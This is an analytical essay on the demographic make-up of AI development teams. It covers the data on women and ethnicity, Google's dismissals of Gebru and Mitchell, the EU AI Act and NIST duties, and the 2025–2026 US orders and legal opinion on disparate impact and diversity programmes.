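Women's share of the people who list AI engineering skills has grown from 23.5% in 2018, and the gender gap narrowed in all but one of 75 countries. Recent American hiring may be lowering women's share. If a workforce of 100 with 34 women hires 20 people, five of them women, the women's share falls from 34% to 32.5%. But LinkedIn's "AI professionals" and "AI roles" are not necessarily the same jobs, so this may not be happening. Teams may also be changing more slowly than before, because a team that hires few newcomers keeps roughly the same members. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024.

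Women hold 13% of executive posts at AI companies and about 19% elsewhere, a gap of six points. HR Brew reported this gap as roughly 15 points, which doesn't match these percentages. The Persistent more plausibly reports that women's share of top posts is about 15 points lower than their share of more junior posts.

Seniority matters because a head of AI, unlike a new recruit, can usually move a deadline. But job titles do not show who chose a prediction target or approved a release. A team of forty could include ten women, none of whom are among the three people who make those decisions.

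### Ethnicity and country

None of these figures covers ethnicity, and company figures on ethnicity are old or too general. West and colleagues reported in 2019 that 2.5% of Google's whole workforce was Black, but that figure doesn't show how many Black people worked on its AI. By the end of 2025, Google, Microsoft and Meta had stopped publishing annual diversity reports.

The US government is also ending its own collection of workforce data. Since 1966 it has required companies with at least 100 employees, and federal contractors with at least 50, to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers by job category every year (Olson and Savage, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, 2026). The EEOC voted two to one on 8 December 2026 to end the requirement (NPR, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, 2026). The reports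 were never a good guide to AI teams, because machine learning engineers and accountants both count as "professionals".

The commission's chair, Andrea Lucas, argues that the reports encourage companies to hire and promote by race or sex, and that the commission can still subpoena the figures when it investigates a company. Karla Gilbride, its general counsel under President Biden, answers that investigators used the reports to decide which employers to investigate. Her point is strong, because a subpoena comes only after that decision.

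Figures by country are no better. The Australia Today's *India's women lead the world in AI skills* cites Stanford HAI as ranking India second to the United States in its number of AI authors and inventors, but reports that women there still hold few senior AI posts. LinkedIn closed its last Chinese service in 2023, so its data are a poor guide to China, one of the largest producers of AI.

A worker's country can matter as much as sex or race when a chatbot has users worldwide. Mihalcea and colleagues, who want a globally diverse workforce, give the example of a Romanian boy who asks an AI system for male role models and gets the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. Almost any Romanian would object to that answer, but a team would discover it only if someone tested the system with that question.

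### Google and its Ethical AI team

In 2020 Google had a team studying harms of this kind, led jointly by Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, one of the two researchers behind *Gender Shades*. Their paper with several others, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, warned that large language models absorb prejudices from more web text than anyone can check, that training them uses a great deal of energy, and that readers mistake their fluency for understanding.

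That November, managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. She asked who had reviewed it and on what grounds, and said that if she got no answer, she would agree a leaving date. She also emailed an internal group for women and their allies, criticising the company's record and urging colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, which she said made no difference. In early December Google cut off her access. The company said it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru says she had not resigned and Google fired her.

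Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, told staff that the authors had given reviewers one day's notice instead of two weeks and had ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Some colleagues disputed this, saying that Google often approved papers at short notice and that its reviewers normally checked for confidential material, not for missing research.

Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell had reportedly been collecting evidence about Gebru's treatment. She said she had tried to use her position to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal.

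An employer may enforce its review and security rules, and outsiders cannot determine whether those were the real reasons. But both women had noticed and raised a problem, and they were more senior than most engineers, yet they still could not get their managers to approve the paper. The dispute was about publishing research, so it does not show that Google ignored a warning about a particular product. Google later promised to simplify its reviews of papers and to judge senior executives partly on diversity goals, but neither promise gave anyone the power to delay a launch.

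### The power to delay a release

That power could matter more than who is on the team. In an earlier invented example, a team with one member from the affected group had a 61% chance of noticing a fault, and a team without one had a 41% chance. If managers act on half of the faults the first team notices and 80% of those the second team notices, the company corrects about 30% of all faults with the first team (0.61 × 0.5) and about 33% with the second (0.41 × 0.8).

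A company could set a limit on the error rate for each group and let someone outside the sales department stop a release that exceeds it. This would cost money, and the person might be too cautious. It also wouldn't stop customers from changing the settings later, as British police did with their match threshold. But an engineer who found a fault would only need to convince that person, whose job is to listen, rather than a manager with a contract to fulfil.

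### What practitioners report

*Diversity and Inclusion in AI* (Malik, Bano and Zowghi, 2025) reports a late-2024 survey of 61 people who work in AI. Two-thirds were men, 70% were Asian and about half had five years' experience or less. The table shows the share who agreed with each statement about diversity or reported each practice at their organisation.

| Belief or practice | Share |
|---|---|
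| Diverse data reduce bias | 87% |
| Diverse and inclusive teams reduce bias | 67% |
| Diversity considered during planning and development | 59% |
| Active recruitment of diverse staff | 51% |
| Diversity considered after development | 41% |
| Bias audits of datasets | 41% |
| Regular audits of how inclusive systems are | 21% |
| Fully implemented policies on diversity in AI | 18% |

Malik and colleagues see a gap between belief and practice. The gap seems real for audits, but a company might reduce bias in its data by other means, and 54% of respondents said theirs collected data from varied groups. The most common measure, at 62%, was anonymising data, which protects privacy but can make bias harder to find. Almost half of respondents said a lack of accurate demographic data was an obstacle.

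The percentages are rough. Only about 11 people reported fully implemented policies, and even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about ten points. The researchers recruited through professional networks and social media, which probably attracted people who cared about the subject, so the real figures could well be lower.

Some of the finer comparisons mean very little. The researchers report that doubts about diverse teams were common among men, but there were only about six sceptics, and men made up 67% of both the sceptics and the whole sample.

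Recruitment and training are the two most common ways of promoting diversity among staff, but neither gives anyone the authority to stop a release. When asked about governance, 54% of respondents said their organisations lacked clear guidelines.

### What the EU and NIST ask for

European law leaves the make-up of teams to companies. Article 95 of the EU's AI Act requires authorities to encourage voluntary codes of conduct, and one suggested aim is "the establishment of inclusive and diverse development teams". The Act does not define such a team, and a company that ignores the suggestion faces no penalty.

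The Act's duties on results are binding for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, welfare and policing. Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to correct them. They may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias, but only under strict conditions. Article 13 requires them, where appropriate, to tell buyers how well a system performs for the particular groups it is meant for. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with the higher limit applying to large companies.

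These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Even a varied team must run tests to meet these duties, and a team of similar people could meet them by testing carefully. This is practical for regulators because they can check an error rate but not what a team would have missed with different members. However, testers look for harms they already know about, so they may miss others.

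In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, recommends that a diverse team inform decisions about an AI system's risks. Its definition of diversity includes disciplines, experience and expertise as well as demographics, which fits the evidence better than a definition based on sex or race alone. The framework also advises organisations to evaluate bias and document the results. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended removing the framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion.

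New York City has gone further than NIST on testing. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly independent bias audit and publish selection rates by sex and ethnicity. The law sets no minimum ratio between groups' selection rates, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

### The US orders on disparate impact and "woke AI"

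In April 2025 President Trump signed an order to end the use of disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). Federal enforcers then dropped the theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). Workers can still bring their own suits against employers.

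A second order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, followed in July 2025. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it calls diversity, equity and inclusion an ideology that distorts answers. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, as Google's Gemini had done. The order covers a model's answers, not the people who build it, and it does not bind companies that don't sell to the government.

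Supporters can point out that Gemini's pictures were wrong and argue that taxpayers should not pay for such errors. Critics fear that "neutral" will come to mean whatever the government in power prefers, and that companies will change their models for all users to keep federal contracts. Paired tests could settle some of these disputes, such as whether a model treats men and women alike, but not what a neutral answer about abortion would be.

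### The June 2026 opinion

The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government on the law, set out the government's legal case in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (9 June 2026). Title VII is the main federal law against discrimination at work.

The office starts from the principle that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results. It argues that nearly every hiring requirement affects one group more than another, so an employer who could be liable for such differences has a reason to adjust its decisions by race. For example, New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam after White candidates did better, and the Supreme Court ruled against the city in 2009. The office concludes that the government may not push employers to discriminate by race, since it may not do so itself.

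The office therefore reads the law as a way to uncover hidden intentional discrimination. An employer only has to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The people suing must prove that the practice itself caused the difference, and that an alternative would work equally well and produce less unequal results.

Suppose an employer's hiring tool selects 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women, while a more expensive alternative would select 38 of the men and 34 of the women. Under the selection guidelines that the EEOC has now voted to withdraw, the employer needed evidence that its tool measured something the job required. Under the office's reading, the tool is presumed to be related to the job, and a rejected applicant's claim could fail because the alternative costs more. The applicant would also have to prove how well the alternative works, usually without access to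 either tool's data.

Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said the opinion would let businesses "hire based on performance", according to the Justice Department. Supporters also object to the paperwork, because the guidelines listed 19 to 34 essential items to document for each kind of study that could justify a test. Few small employers could do that without a consultant.

The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reply that the office misdescribes how disparate-impact cases work and misreads the statute's text and purpose, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former EEOC leaders call the opinion a risk to employers. The law firm Epstein Becker Green points out that the opinion binds only the EEOC, so a company that relied on it could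 still lose in court. The opinion also does not cover age discrimination, so it does not address the large age claim against Workday.

The sharpest disagreement is about testing. The office objects that employers often cannot know whether a practice harms a group until they study its effects by group, which brings race into almost every decision. But without such a study, an employer may never find a feature that rejects Black applicants and has nothing to do with the job. In the New Haven case, the Supreme Court said that before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it to be fair to everyone. The office is stricter and treats even a neutral change as discrimination if it is meant to alter the racial balance. A developer who removes a feature unrelated to the job after a bias test could therefore get different advice from different lawyers.

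In a footnote to the opinion, the office also rejects the idea that a racially diverse workforce is a business necessity and says that race can never be a qualification for a job. On this view, a company may not prefer a Black engineer for a design team in the hope of a fairer product. It could presumably still look for someone who knows African American English or has worked in a benefits office, if the job required it and people of any race could apply. Some of the best evidence for varied teams concerns this kind of knowledge.

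### Companies' retreat from diversity programmes

Large technology companies had begun to cut back their diversity programmes well before the opinion. In January 2025 another of Trump's orders required federal contractors to certify that they ran no unlawful diversity programmes. That month Meta closed its diversity team and stopped requiring managers to consider a varied list of candidates, citing a changing legal and policy landscape. In February Google dropped its hiring targets for under-represented groups and said that, as a federal contractor, it was reviewing its other programmes. Apple did not follow, and its shareholders voted overwhelmingly that month against a proposal to abolish its programmes.

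Lucas told NPR that some companies had offered hiring managers financial incentives to meet diversity targets, and that an employer breaks the law if race or sex is even part of the reason for a decision. After Gebru's departure, Google promised to judge executives partly on diversity goals, which is close to what Lucas objects to.

Sarah Steinberg of LinkedIn told Carrier Management that she fears an AI economy "shaped without the perspectives and talent of half the workforce". But announcements of overall hiring targets do not show whether any AI team has changed, because a company can meet such a target by recruiting in departments that do not work on its AI.
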